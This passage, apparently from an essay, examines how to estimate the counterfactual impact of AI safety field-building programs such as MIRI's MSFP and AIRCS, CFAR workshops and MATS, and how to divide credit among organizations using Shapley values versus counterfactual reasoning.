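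A count of current jobs also leaves out people who worked in alignment for a few years and then left. Others may enter the field only later. Shlegeris described a talented candidate who turned down work at MIRI because advanced AI seemed a long way off, but who thought they might return to the area after a few years in another job. A 2019 count would have left that person out, even if MIRI's recruiting had started them thinking about AI safety.

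### Applicants just above and below the line

One way to get N close to P₀ is to compare the last few people admitted with the first few rejected. If staff score applicants and set a cutoff, the people just above and below it should be very similar, and a jump in later careers at the cutoff is probably due to the program. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

It works best when small differences in score are mostly noise, which seems to be true of judgments about young researchers. When one senior researcher later assessed 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale, the scores barely differed from the initial ratings on average, but the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two strongest performers had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

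The main difficulty for MIRI would be sample size. Suppose that 10% of people near the admission cutoff would become alignment researchers anyway, and that a program raises this to 20%, which would be a very good result. A study would need about 196 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The five editions of MSFP combined had only a little over 100 places. If the program raised the rate from 10% to 40%, about 29 people on each side would be enough. The 2018 program had 30 places, so comparing its fellows with an equal number of near misses could have revealed an effect that large, as long as the two groups were similar.

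Near-miss comparisons also reveal little about the strongest participants. Someone who selects people for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programs, argued that a course of 15 people exists mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would miss most of that value. But the best applicants are also the most likely to get into the field on their own. Scott Garrabrant, for example, was such a strong fellow that a near-miss comparison would never have included him, but he was already working on MIRI's problems before he came.

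### Waiting lists and finalists

A waiting list makes the comparison simpler, because whether somebody on it gets a place depends partly on how many other people drop out, which has nothing to do with that person's abilities. MSFP had a waiting list in 2019, but MIRI hasn't published how long it was or how many people on it got places.

Researchers outside AI have followed finalists on a much larger scale. In *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowships that bring people into government work. It compared fellows with finalists who had similar backgrounds and motivation, and followed both groups' careers through professional profiles for up to 19 years. Comparing how each group's employment changed over time removes any fixed difference between the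 groups, but it still assumes that employment would have changed in the same way in both groups without the fellowships.

In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years after the fellowships began. Finalists had more often gone into education, consulting or the private sector. These fellowships are a route into government employment, so the 30-point gap can't be used to estimate the effect of a five-day workshop on AI risk. The method of comparing participants with finalists would transfer more easily than the result, because information about where alignment researchers work also tends to be public.

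In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety programs and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. ML4Good responded by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort.

MATS has much of what it would need to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff, since language models score its applications and about 600 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 reached the final stage. But only about 120 of those 600, or 20%, received offers. Suppose a fellowship raised someone's chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points. If applicants just above the 600th place received offers at the average rate or lower, their chance of a safety career would be at most about six points higher than that of applicants just below. The waiting lists for individual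 mentors would allow a sharper comparison, although each list is short.

MATS staff have objected to choosing fellows at random, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick whom they work with. They also pointed out that the most important results take six to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but a study of past applicants who narrowly missed admission wouldn't change who gets in.

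Some rejected applicants also get training later, by reapplying or by going to a different program. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants for summer 2026, about 26%, had applied before. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found that over 10% of fellows at nine programs went on to a second fellowship. If a rejected MSFP applicant attended AIRCS the same autumn, comparing that person with an MSFP fellow would measure the difference between two MIRI programs, which would make MSFP's effect look smaller than it was.

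### Recording where people started

A program can at least record what its participants were doing when they arrived. In 2022, BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, asked applicants to an introductory alignment course about their career history, experience in AI safety and plans. It made 342 offers from 450 applications, and staff estimated from the answers that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety.

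By January 2024, staff had looked up each person online and sent a survey. They found 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, or 36% of the total. Without the baseline, BlueDot could have credited the course with all 123. Subtracting the 18 people in the baseline leaves 105.

Of those 105 people, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. So the course may have diverted anywhere from somewhat under 20 to 105 people from other careers, depending on how many of the 85 would have carried out their plans without it. BlueDot thinks the course mainly helped those 85 get into the field faster.

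Even the count of 20 is uncertain, because a baseline doesn't provide a comparison group, and some of the 20 might have found the subject another way during those two years. BlueDot also had no reliable record of who attended sessions in 2022, so a few of the people it counts as successes may have done little of the course.

MIRI could have done something like this for MSFP. The program's 2019 application form already covered applicants' backgrounds and research interests, but not their career plans. I expect the baseline would have been higher than BlueDot's 5%, because MSFP asked for much more prior interest than an introductory course does.

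### Alumni who don't answer surveys

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and again in 2025. The 2024 survey had a response rate of 46%. Suppose that 80% of those who replied were working on alignment (an invented figure). They would make up 37% of all alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 91%, if all of them did. Either extreme is very unlikely, but people with good news are probably more willing to report it.

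Thirty percent of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field, so much of their success could be due to whom MATS selected rather than to the program itself.

The 2025 survey also shows how much definitions matter. MATS's table puts 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents at an AI safety organization, but the written summary of the same survey gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The table also puts at least half of each cohort at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap or one of the figures is wrong. MATS treats the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact. That is sensible given who replied, although MATS also counted missing answers as negative, which lowers some of the figures.

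For the basic question of where people work, a program can avoid most of these problems by looking up every participant, as BlueDot did.

### Why MIRI has no published comparison

There seems to be no public comparison of admitted and rejected applicants for MSFP or AIRCS. Neither MIRI nor CFAR has explained why, but some reasons are likely. CFAR had little staff time for evaluation, and the MSFP cohorts were too small to show a modest effect. AIRCS may not have had a clear cutoff for admission, since Shlegeris invited people based on conversations and sometimes to see whether MIRI should hire them. Publishing the careers of people MIRI turned away would also raise privacy concerns, though a study could report totals without names.

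MATS staff say that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. A funder may have privately investigated MIRI's programs too.

The 2018 summer program would be the best place to start a retrospective study. It turned away roughly 140 people, and eight years have passed, long enough for most of them to have settled into a career. If MIRI still has its admissions notes, someone could find the applicants staff nearly accepted and look up where they work now.

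## Estimating who would have entered the field anyway

MSFP and AIRCS have no comparison group, so the remaining option is to guess what each alumnus would have done without the program. CFAR published two attempts at this before AIRCS began, a set of case studies and a survey followed by interviews. Both mostly concern CFAR's own workshops, but they include fellows from MIRI's first summer program and several people MIRI later hired.

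### What a workshop can change

A workshop can affect a research career in at least four ways. It can change:

- whether someone enters the field at all
- when they enter it
- which organization they join or which problem they work on
- how good they become at research

Under CFAR's published wording, any of these could count as a "non-trivial causal role". It is a much stronger claim that someone would not have entered the field otherwise. Suppose a graduate student plans to apply to MIRI in the spring, and a workshop persuades them to apply the autumn before. The workshop caused the earlier application, but a year later the field has the same number of researchers as it would have had without the workshop.

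A workshop can lead someone to a job without being necessary for it. If a participant gets a job after hearing about it at an AIRCS workshop, but a friend would have mentioned it a week later, the workshop made almost no difference.

### The case studies of January 2017

For its case studies, CFAR chose alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), especially through AI safety. It compared each person's path with a guess at what they would have done without CFAR. The cases show how large the effects were in examples CFAR wanted to highlight, but not how often a workshop has such effects, because these were people who had done well.

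CFAR described five MIRI researchers. Scott Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had attended the 2015 MSFP, and the other three had attended ordinary CFAR workshops.

Benya Fallenstein had collaborated with MIRI and discussed a full-time job there before coming to a workshop in July 2013. Fallenstein was very reluctant to leave a PhD program but found it hard to say why. Soon afterwards, Fallenstein worked out the reasons in a conversation with a CFAR staff member, and they turned out to be fixable. CFAR did not estimate how likely Fallenstein was to take the job anyway.

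Jessica Taylor's default plan was to do machine learning research at Google and hope that it would have some effect on AI safety. She spent much of a January 2015 workshop thinking about her career and chose MIRI. She guessed that there was a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined MIRI without the workshop. By her numbers, CFAR added between 0.1 and 0.5 of a researcher to MIRI in expectation. The gain to alignment as a whole could be smaller, since she might have ended up doing safety work at Google.

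Benson-Tilsen was already a logic graduate student interested in AI safety when he came to MSFP. He had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. The program convinced him he could start immediately, so it mainly changed when he entered the field.

Nate Soares's estimate for MIRI as a whole concerned the quality of the work, which a count of researchers doesn't measure. He thought CFAR had made MIRI's staff more effective, and that this accounted for 5% to 10% of MIRI's total research output. One of his examples was double crux, a CFAR technique in which two people look for the question their disagreement depends on. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so if they did all the research in equal amounts, Soares's figure equals the output of 0.3 to 0.6 of a fellow. Taylor put the effect on her own productivity higher, at 15% to 20%.

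The cases also show one person's entry leading to another's. Soares had attended a MIRI research workshop, and MIRI brought him on in 2014 because Fallenstein asked after him. He expected that he would otherwise have taken at least a couple more years to get involved. If CFAR's conversation with Fallenstein was decisive, it also helped bring in Soares, who became MIRI's next executive director and was not one of the people CFAR was advising that day.

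Long chains of events make it harder to guess who would have entered the field anyway. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, went to an early CFAR-style workshop in 2011, before she had given AI safety much thought. There she met people from Boston's rationality community, which she joined that autumn. Through them she co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and she met DeepMind's leaders at the institute's 2015 conference. Suppose a career like hers needed three such steps, and each had an independent 80% chance of happening without the workshop. The chance of all three happening without it would be 0.8³, or about 51%, so a workshop with a fairly small effect on each step could have decided the outcome about half the time.

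### Garrabrant, LaVictoire and a LessWrong commenter

CFAR quoted from two of the MIRI researchers' accounts. Garrabrant wrote that before MSFP he had a year left in graduate school and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. People at the program got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an unusual time, so he finished his PhD in five months. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc.

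Garrabrant would therefore most likely have ended up at MIRI anyway, only later. Even six months of his time may have been worth a lot, since Soares considered Garrabrant's work on logical induction, an approach to logical uncertainty, MIRI's most important result in five years.

Patrick LaVictoire attended a CFAR workshop in 2012, left academia for Silicon Valley, and joined MIRI in 2015. He thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but added that he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions.

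LaVictoire did join, so his figures need one more step. Imagine 100 people in his position in 2012. With CFAR, 60 of them end up at MIRI, and without it, 30 do. If CFAR put nobody off, 30 of the 60 who joined would have joined regardless:

chance that he would have joined anyway = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5

So by his own estimate it's a coin toss whether MIRI would have had LaVictoire without CFAR.

A third account is about writing rather than employment. In CFAR's *We Run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said they probably wouldn't have started their "multi-agent sequence", a series of essays, without CFAR's mentorship training and some related conversations. The commenter credited the two together and may not know whether either alone would have been enough.

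### The 2017 alumni survey

In May 2016 CFAR began surveying all its alumni about whether it had increased their positive impact on the world, and in June 2017 it sent a longer version. CFAR (2017) reported about 450 respondents, roughly half of its 894 alumni at the time.

CFAR explained the scoring in its impact report later that year. Staff read each response and recorded an "increase in expected impact" (IEI) if the person met three conditions:

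1. Their current path seemed high-impact.
2. It was substantially better than their old path.
3. CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

Future work could count if the person was taking concrete steps toward it. Staff found 159 people with an IEI, a few of whom they confirmed through conversations. That is 18% of all alumni, or about 35% of the number who responded. Staff sorted the 159 by main type of work.

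| Main type of work | People with an IEI |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| On a path toward technical AI safety, with no job or track record yet | 28 |
| Other careers inspired by effective altruism | 27 |
| Effective altruism or AI organizations, except MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| CFAR and two related summer programs for students | 13 |
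| Other | 8 |

Most of these people were not alignment researchers. At most 34 did technical alignment work, counting everyone in the MIRI row and everyone at the other organizations. The real figure was lower because the other organizations included charity evaluators and a career-advice service. The 28 people on their way into technical safety might have raised it later.

CFAR's test for donors was stricter than its test for career changes because it explicitly compared what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A donor had to have given at least $5,000 more to effective charities than they would have given in expectation without CFAR, or to have made comparable plans to give 5% of their income. For a career change, CFAR only had to have played a "significant role".

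The survey also missed people. Staff recorded about a quarter of respondents, or around 110 people if that share is right, as having no IEI because their answers gave too little information to judge. Some of them could have had large changes to report.

### Why AI-focused programs scored 3.3 times as high

Staff also rated the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10, a scale they borrowed from 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organization. They found it less helpful than they had hoped. CFAR thought people's impact differed by more than the factor of 100 that the scale covers, and it had no good way to decide whether somebody at the top deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200.

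On this scale, a participant in a special AI-focused program had roughly 3.3 times the increase of a participant in a mainline workshop, as CFAR calls its ordinary workshops. The AI-focused programs were MSFP, the Workshop on AI Safety Strategy, and the 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers. AIRCS didn't exist yet, so the ratio doesn't directly measure its effect.

Some people had attended several programs, and CFAR couldn't tell which had caused their IEI. It tried two ways around this:

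- It gave every program a person had attended full credit for their score, which produced a ratio of 3.7.
- It gave all the credit to the first program a person had attended, which produced a ratio of 2.9.

The 3.3 is the average of 3.7 and 2.9, which come from two ways of assigning credit. If someone attends a mainline workshop, then MSFP, and then joins MIRI with a score of 10, giving full credit for every attendance assigns 10 points each to the workshop and MSFP, though only 10 points of change occurred. Crediting only the first program gives MSFP nothing, even if the person decided to join MIRI during the fellowship. Averaging doesn't fix either problem.

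The ratings also favor AI-focused programs. People at MIRI and at other AI or effective altruism organizations had the highest average scores, and donors had some of the lowest. If MSFP and a mainline workshop each changed ten careers, but MSFP's alumni went to MIRI and the workshop's alumni gave money, MSFP would score higher. A reader who doesn't share CFAR's view of the value of MIRI's work should expect a smaller ratio.

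The AI-focused programs also admitted different people. Among participants CFAR knew had been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community beforehand, 32% had an IEI, compared with 14% of the others. The third condition should exclude anyone who was already on their current path, but only if staff can recognize them. CFAR warned that the factors that predicted an IEI hadn't necessarily caused it.

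The ratio is per participant. MSFP lasted two to three weeks and a mainline workshop about five days, so a summer fellow could gain 3.3 times as much as a workshop participant without gaining more per day.

### Interviews with the most successful alumni

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It chose people whose impact it seemed plausible CFAR had contributed to, and left out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two didn't respond or didn't want a profile. CFAR dropped another five because the organization didn't seem to have affected their path much, which left 22.

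CFAR had thought it plausible that it mattered to all 29 people, but after a closer look it changed its mind about five of the 27 who took part (19%). Staff who judge a career without an interview may well make the same mistake.

The interviews were better designed than an ordinary satisfaction survey. CFAR asked people what "counterfactual you" would be doing if they had never encountered CFAR. People who want to sound positive will tend to say that this other self would be doing valuable things too, which works against the temptation to flatter CFAR. Interviewers also asked about other influences and later sent each person a profile of about two pages to check.

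Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them in technical roles. CFAR judged that an AI-focused program was the most influential part of its involvement with four of those nine, although only about one in nine of its programs focused on AI. That is some evidence that MSFP and the other special programs had an effect. But all 12 had known about AI risk before they came to CFAR, it was already a major focus for eight of them, and some had worked with MIRI.

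Staff then estimated how likely each person was to be doing roughly the same thing anyway, and what percentage of the responsibility belonged to CFAR. They concluded that for 13 of the 22, the increase in expected impact was at least comparable to the value of a new hire at an effective altruism organization. CFAR reasonably kept the profiles private, but it didn't publish even an average of the percentages.

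When Anna Salamon invited questions from possible donors at the end of 2017, one reader asked what the threshold was for saying that CFAR had "affected" someone, and whether to expect another 22 such people the next year. CFAR's impact report lists the questions that staff considered but gives no cutoff. The 22 had accumulated since CFAR began in 2012, or about four a year, although CFAR interviewed only a small fraction of its alumni and had surely missed some. Salamon had argued that the good CFAR did grew almost in line with the number of free programs it could run, but conceded that she knew no good way to measure this.

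### How well people can judge what they would have done

In 2017, CFAR said it was generally more sure of its role in enabling a person's impact than of how large that impact would be. CFAR (2019) was more cautious, writing that even in the clearest cases, neither its staff nor the participants had "a great ability to predict" what would have happened without CFAR. The same post gives the nine AIRCS careers and the 15 careers from the backward count, so this caveat applies to both.

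Research on job training gives a good reason to take the warning seriously. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' opinions of a large US training program with results from an experimental evaluation of it. The opinions were unrelated to the estimated effects, but they were correlated with how much service people had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the program. Their later book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, called their work the first attempt to assess such ratings, even though managers of training programs already relied on them widely.

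Alignment researchers could easily make the same mistake. Someone who got a lot of attention during three weeks at MSFP, improved greatly and now has a job they love at MIRI may give the program all the credit. This is a real worry for the 22 profiles because CFAR interviewed alumni with especially good outcomes.

Still, a workshop participant sometimes has better information than a trainee guessing what they would have earned. Garrabrant knew which two jobs he was choosing between, and Milchior knew that the application to MIRI came before the invitation to AIRCS. Checkable facts like these deserve more weight than a general feeling that a workshop was important.

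Alumni and staff may also disagree about how much the workshops mattered. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reported that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. By December, staff judged that the workshops had played a non-trivial role in nine of 12 placements, or 75%. The December figure includes internships, and "substantial" sounds stricter than "non-trivial", so the gap doesn't prove that staff were too generous. An estimate based on the alumni's own judgment would start from about four people rather than nine.

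### Turning causal roles into added researchers

Let p be the probability that a person whose career AIRCS influenced would have entered the field anyway. If p is the same for all nine, the expected number of researchers that AIRCS added is:

added researchers = 9(1 − p)

If p, the probability that someone would have entered the field anyway, differs from person to person, the same formula works with the average p. For the 15 careers, it gives 15(1 − p). The two groups probably overlap, so adding their results would count some people twice.

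| Chance of entering anyway (p) | Added, of the 9 AIRCS careers | AIRCS workshops per added researcher | Added, of the 15 careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 3 |

So the same nine careers could mean about seven extra researchers or about two. Even if we knew that p was exactly 0.5, the true number could differ from 4.5 by chance. If the nine cases were independent, there would be an 82% chance that the number was between three and six.

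The case studies suggest that p was often 0.5 or higher. LaVictoire's numbers give 0.5, Taylor's give 0.5 to 0.9, and Garrabrant thought he would "most likely" have joined anyway. CFAR chose these people as examples of its success, so it is hard to argue that p was much lower among similar people.

But p could have been far lower for the newcomers at AIRCS. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the nine were already heading for MIRI and had a p of 0.8, while the other three were newcomers with a p of 0.2. AIRCS would then have added 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6 researchers, two-thirds of them newcomers.

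MATS, a later program whose participants already had a strong interest in the field, provides a rough comparison. It asked the scholars from its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done that winter instead. Twenty-four percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% mentioned it with one. Scholars could give several answers, so the share who might have done alignment research anyway was between 24% and 37%. The question covered only that winter, and others who would have spent it taking classes or working at a technology company could have entered the field a year later.

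### When a program only brings entry forward

If all nine AIRCS graduates would have entered the field anyway one year later, and starting early didn't make them leave any sooner, AIRCS added nine years of research but no new researchers. On the same assumptions, the gain for the 15 careers in the backward count would be 15 years. If a career in the field lasts ten years, these gains equal 0.9 and 1.5 careers.

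Most programs probably do some of both. With a ten-year career and a one-year head start, the formula becomes:

added years of research = 9 × [10(1 − p) + 1 × p]

At p = 0.8 this gives 25.2 years. The people who would never have entered account for 18 of those years, even though they are a small minority, and the people who would have entered later account for the other 7.2.

A head start matters more over a shorter horizon. If only the next three years of research matter, because advanced AI will arrive by then, getting someone into the field a year early is worth a third as much as adding a researcher who would never have entered it. MATS staff have made roughly this argument. They say their main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and they don't expect all of those people to owe their jobs to the program.

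The delays in CFAR's case studies ranged from half a year for Garrabrant to several years for Benson-Tilsen. Because of such delays, the number of researchers a program added also depends on when they are counted, and it can fall over time even if nobody leaves the field. If AIRCS brought someone into the field in mid-2019 who would otherwise have entered in mid-2020, the field had one more researcher in December 2019 because of AIRCS, but by December 2020 it had no more than it would have had anyway.

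A program can at least ask about delay separately, as MATS did for its alumni's publications. Ten percent of alumni said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Eight percent said the quality was much higher. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but pooling those two answers loses most of the information, because "possibly" might mean a 10% chance and "probably" 90%.

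### If MIRI would have hired someone else

The calculation so far also assumes that a recruit takes nobody else's place. If MIRI has one vacancy, it might choose an AIRCS graduate who would do 10 units of good research over a runner-up who would do 8. If MIRI would otherwise have hired the runner-up, who instead leaves the field, the gain is the difference of 2 units. The gain is the full 10 if MIRI would otherwise have left the post empty, or if the runner-up finds an equally useful alignment job elsewhere that nobody else would have filled.

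If there is a 50% chance that MIRI would otherwise have hired the runner-up, and the runner-up leaves the field when not hired, the expected gain is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 units, or 60% of a researcher. On that estimate, the nine AIRCS careers would count as 4.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 researchers at p = 0.5. If every post would otherwise have gone to an equally close runner-up, they would count as only 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

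Soares thought replacement was unlikely at MIRI. In the case studies he said a shortage of talent had heavily limited MIRI's research team from 2013 to 2016, and that if one researcher hadn't joined, the team would most likely have been smaller. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematician's view that several other 2015 fellows would have taken jobs if MIRI had been able to hire them. Both could be right if MIRI didn't consider those fellows strong enough. But if money was the limit in 2015, hiring one fellow meant not hiring another, and the gain from each hire was smaller than Soares implied.

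For the AIRCS years, his view looks fairly strong. MIRI grew pickier about engineers, which suggests that it preferred leaving a position unfilled to hiring a weaker candidate. But if an organization takes a fixed number of interns each summer, an AIRCS graduate who gets a place has very likely displaced another applicant.

In its 2017 profiles, CFAR asked how replaceable each person was and how large a donation an employer would have accepted in their place, but its own staff answered these questions. Employers are better placed to answer them. Each time it hired an AIRCS graduate, MIRI could have recorded who the other finalists were and what it would have done if the graduate had declined the job.

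## Dividing credit among MIRI, CFAR and other programs

If half of the nine people whose careers AIRCS influenced would have entered the field anyway, AIRCS added about 4.5 researchers. But MIRI and CFAR ran AIRCS together, and some of its graduates also attended other programs. MIRI's share of the credit for those 4.5 depends on what each organization could have done without the others and on the rule used to divide credit for a joint result.

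### When separate claims don't add up

An organization's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a programmer became an alignment researcher because of an AIRCS workshop that needed both MIRI and CFAR, each organization has a counterfactual impact of one researcher. Their impacts add up to two researchers, although only one person changed careers.

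*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that this only looks like a paradox. To measure MIRI's impact, you imagine a world without MIRI in which CFAR still exists, and that world has one fewer researcher. To measure their combined impact, you imagine a world without either, which also has just one fewer researcher. The separate figures for MIRI and CFAR are both right, but adding them counts the same researcher twice.

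Separate claims can also add up to too little. Suppose the programmer went to AIRCS and to a workshop at CHAI, and either would have been enough. Without AIRCS they would still have become a researcher, so its counterfactual impact is zero, and so is that of the CHAI workshop. Yet without both, the field would have one fewer researcher. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both worked out, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

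Most real cases are less extreme, because organizations find something else to do when a partner drops out. If MIRI hadn't paid for AIRCS, CFAR's staff might have run more of their ordinary workshops, or another event like their 2016 workshop for machine learning people. To use invented numbers, suppose that MIRI and CFAR together produce one researcher, while CFAR alone would have produced 0.4 in expectation and MIRI alone 0.2. MIRI's counterfactual impact is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and CFAR's is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. These sum to 1.4, which is still more than the one researcher they produced, but by less than before.

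Joey Savoie (2018) worried in *Triple counting impact in EA* that effective altruism organizations were overcounting in this way. If a result needs five groups and each takes full credit, together they claim 500% of it. In one of his examples, a person gives $1,000 after contact with four organizations that may each have spent $500 to bring in the donation. Each reports a return of two to one, but together they have spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Similarly, several training programs could each list the same researcher as a success.

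Someone from 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that such cases are fairly uncommon. It rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change, and it usually assumed that the person would have made the same change anyway, six months to four years later. If every organization were this cautious, their combined claims to a career change would seldom exceed 100%. CFAR's published counts include each career in full, whether CFAR thought its share of the credit was 10% or 90%.

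### How the Shapley value divides a researcher

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds when it joins. That amount depends on who is already there, so you repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average:

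φᵢ = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ with i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here φᵢ is contributor i's share of the credit, n is the number of contributors, and v(S) is what a group S would achieve by itself. Pᵢ is the group that joined before i in a given order, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

Suppose again that AIRCS needed both organizations to produce its researcher. MIRI adds nothing if it joins first, because CFAR hasn't joined yet, and one researcher if it joins second. Its average contribution is 1/2 of a researcher, and so is CFAR's.

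Now suppose either of two programs would have been enough. Whichever joins first adds the researcher and the other adds nothing, so each program's Shapley value is again 1/2, even though its counterfactual impact is 0 here and was 1 in the AIRCS case.

The division is less even with a third contributor. Suppose an AIRCS graduate also attends a later fellowship, L, which would have been enough by itself, while MIRI and CFAR would have been enough only together.

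| Order of joining | Who adds the researcher |
|---|---|
| MIRI, CFAR, L | CFAR |
| MIRI, L, CFAR | L |
| CFAR, MIRI, L | MIRI |
| CFAR, L, MIRI | L |
| L, MIRI, CFAR | L |
| L, CFAR, MIRI | L |

L adds the researcher in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 of the credit, while MIRI and CFAR get 1/6 each. L's share is larger because L is enough on its own. All three have a counterfactual impact of zero, since the person would still have become a researcher if any one of them had been missing.

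The calculation gives L most of the credit for someone who was already in the field when L began, which may seem odd, and it leaves out the head start that AIRCS gave this person. Suppose the person works in alignment for ten years, and L could only have brought them in after three. The first three years required both MIRI and CFAR, so each gets credit for 1.5 years. MIRI also gets a sixth of the other seven years, or about 1.2 years. Its total is about 2.7 of the ten years, or 27%, compared with 17% without counting the head start.

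The result also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. If MIRI and CFAR count as one contributor, AIRCS, then either of two programs would have been enough, and AIRCS gets 1/2. If MIRI and CFAR split that evenly, MIRI gets 1/4 instead of 1/6, although nothing about the workshop has changed. *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) lists several reasonable requirements that the Shapley value fails, including that such grouping shouldn't change the credit. Another is that credit should reflect effort. If a workshop needs both organizations, each gets half, even if one of them did nearly all the work.

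Counting more contributors reduces each one's share. The researcher was surely necessary, so if we count them too, MIRI, CFAR and the researcher get 1/3 each. If a funder was also necessary, each gets 1/4. MIRI's share of the 4.5 researchers is 2.25, 1.5 or about 1.1, depending only on whether we count two, three or four contributors.

For two organizations that together produce one researcher, the formula becomes very simple. If m is what MIRI would have achieved alone and c is what CFAR would have achieved alone, then:

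MIRI's share = (1 + m − c) ÷ 2

With the earlier numbers, m = 0.2 and c = 0.4, MIRI gets 0.4 of the credit and CFAR gets 0.6. An even split is correct only if the two would have done equally well on their own.

### The argument for sharing credit

Sempere prefers the Shapley value partly because it has four attractive properties, which no other rule combines:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors who make the same difference to every group get the same share.
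- If a project has two parts, a contributor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.
- A contributor that never changes the result gets nothing.

He also thinks that organizations make worse choices when each tries to maximize its own counterfactual impact. In an example he borrows, two donors have $1,000 each. They can pay for a $2,000 project together, which does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 units for the joint project, because it needs both of them, but only 10 for a separate one, even though the two separate projects do 20 units in total. Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximize those will choose the separate projects.

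MIRI and CFAR could have faced a similar temptation, though there is no evidence that either reasoned this way. If neither could run a workshop alone, both could claim every researcher it produced. A joint workshop might therefore look better in their annual reports than two separate programs that brought more people into the field.

In the comments under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, one reply to the same example argued that a donor who measured impact properly would talk to the other donor, because persuading them to switch together adds five units, which is itself counterfactual impact. The commenter who had raised the example accepted this in theory but doubted that organizations calculate their impact that way. Both points seem right. CFAR's published counts, for example, don't include any estimate of what else MIRI and CFAR could have done with the same staff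 and money.

Sempere also applies the rule to hiring. Suppose an organization has one opening and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organization's counterfactual impact is everything the new hire achieves, and each applicant's is zero. The Shapley value gives the organization 75% and each applicant about 8%. In general, with n such applicants the employer's share is n ÷ (n + 1). (Sempere's figure for seven applicants, 85.71%, is actually the figure for six.)

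MIRI was often the employer as well as an organizer of the AIRCS workshop. Credit for creating a job belongs to MIRI's research program and its funders, so creating the job shouldn't count as evidence that AIRCS worked.

### The argument for counterfactual impact

A share of the credit can mislead someone deciding what to do next, who needs to know what their action will change. A comment under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a project worth $1 billion that will fail unless you contribute $2. If you take only a billionth of the credit, because others have done so much more, your contribution appears to be worth $1, so you keep your $2 and the project fails.

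The same thing can happen when others would do the work anyway. Suppose a MIRI researcher has a free week and could teach at a workshop that will produce one researcher, but another instructor is ready to teach it just as well. The MIRI researcher could instead mentor an intern who would otherwise have no mentor, which would add 0.4 of a researcher in expectation. A simple Shapley calculation gives the MIRI researcher 1/2 for teaching and 0.4 for mentoring. But the workshop will produce the same result without the MIRI researcher, who should therefore mentor the intern.

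Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that this calculation is wrong because, if the other instructor has already committed to teaching, the workshop should be taken as given and the MIRI researcher adds nothing by joining. That's a good answer, but it relies on the ordinary counterfactual comparison. The two methods differ only when several people's decisions are still open, and then it is often best for them to decide together.

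Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* argues against the view that each person's impact is an equal share of what the group achieves. In one example, 100 trapped miners can be saved if any four people stand on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people, in which case a fifth rescuer will take your place. The equal-share view credits you with 25 lives if you stay and ten if you leave, even though 110 people live if you leave and only 100 if you stay.

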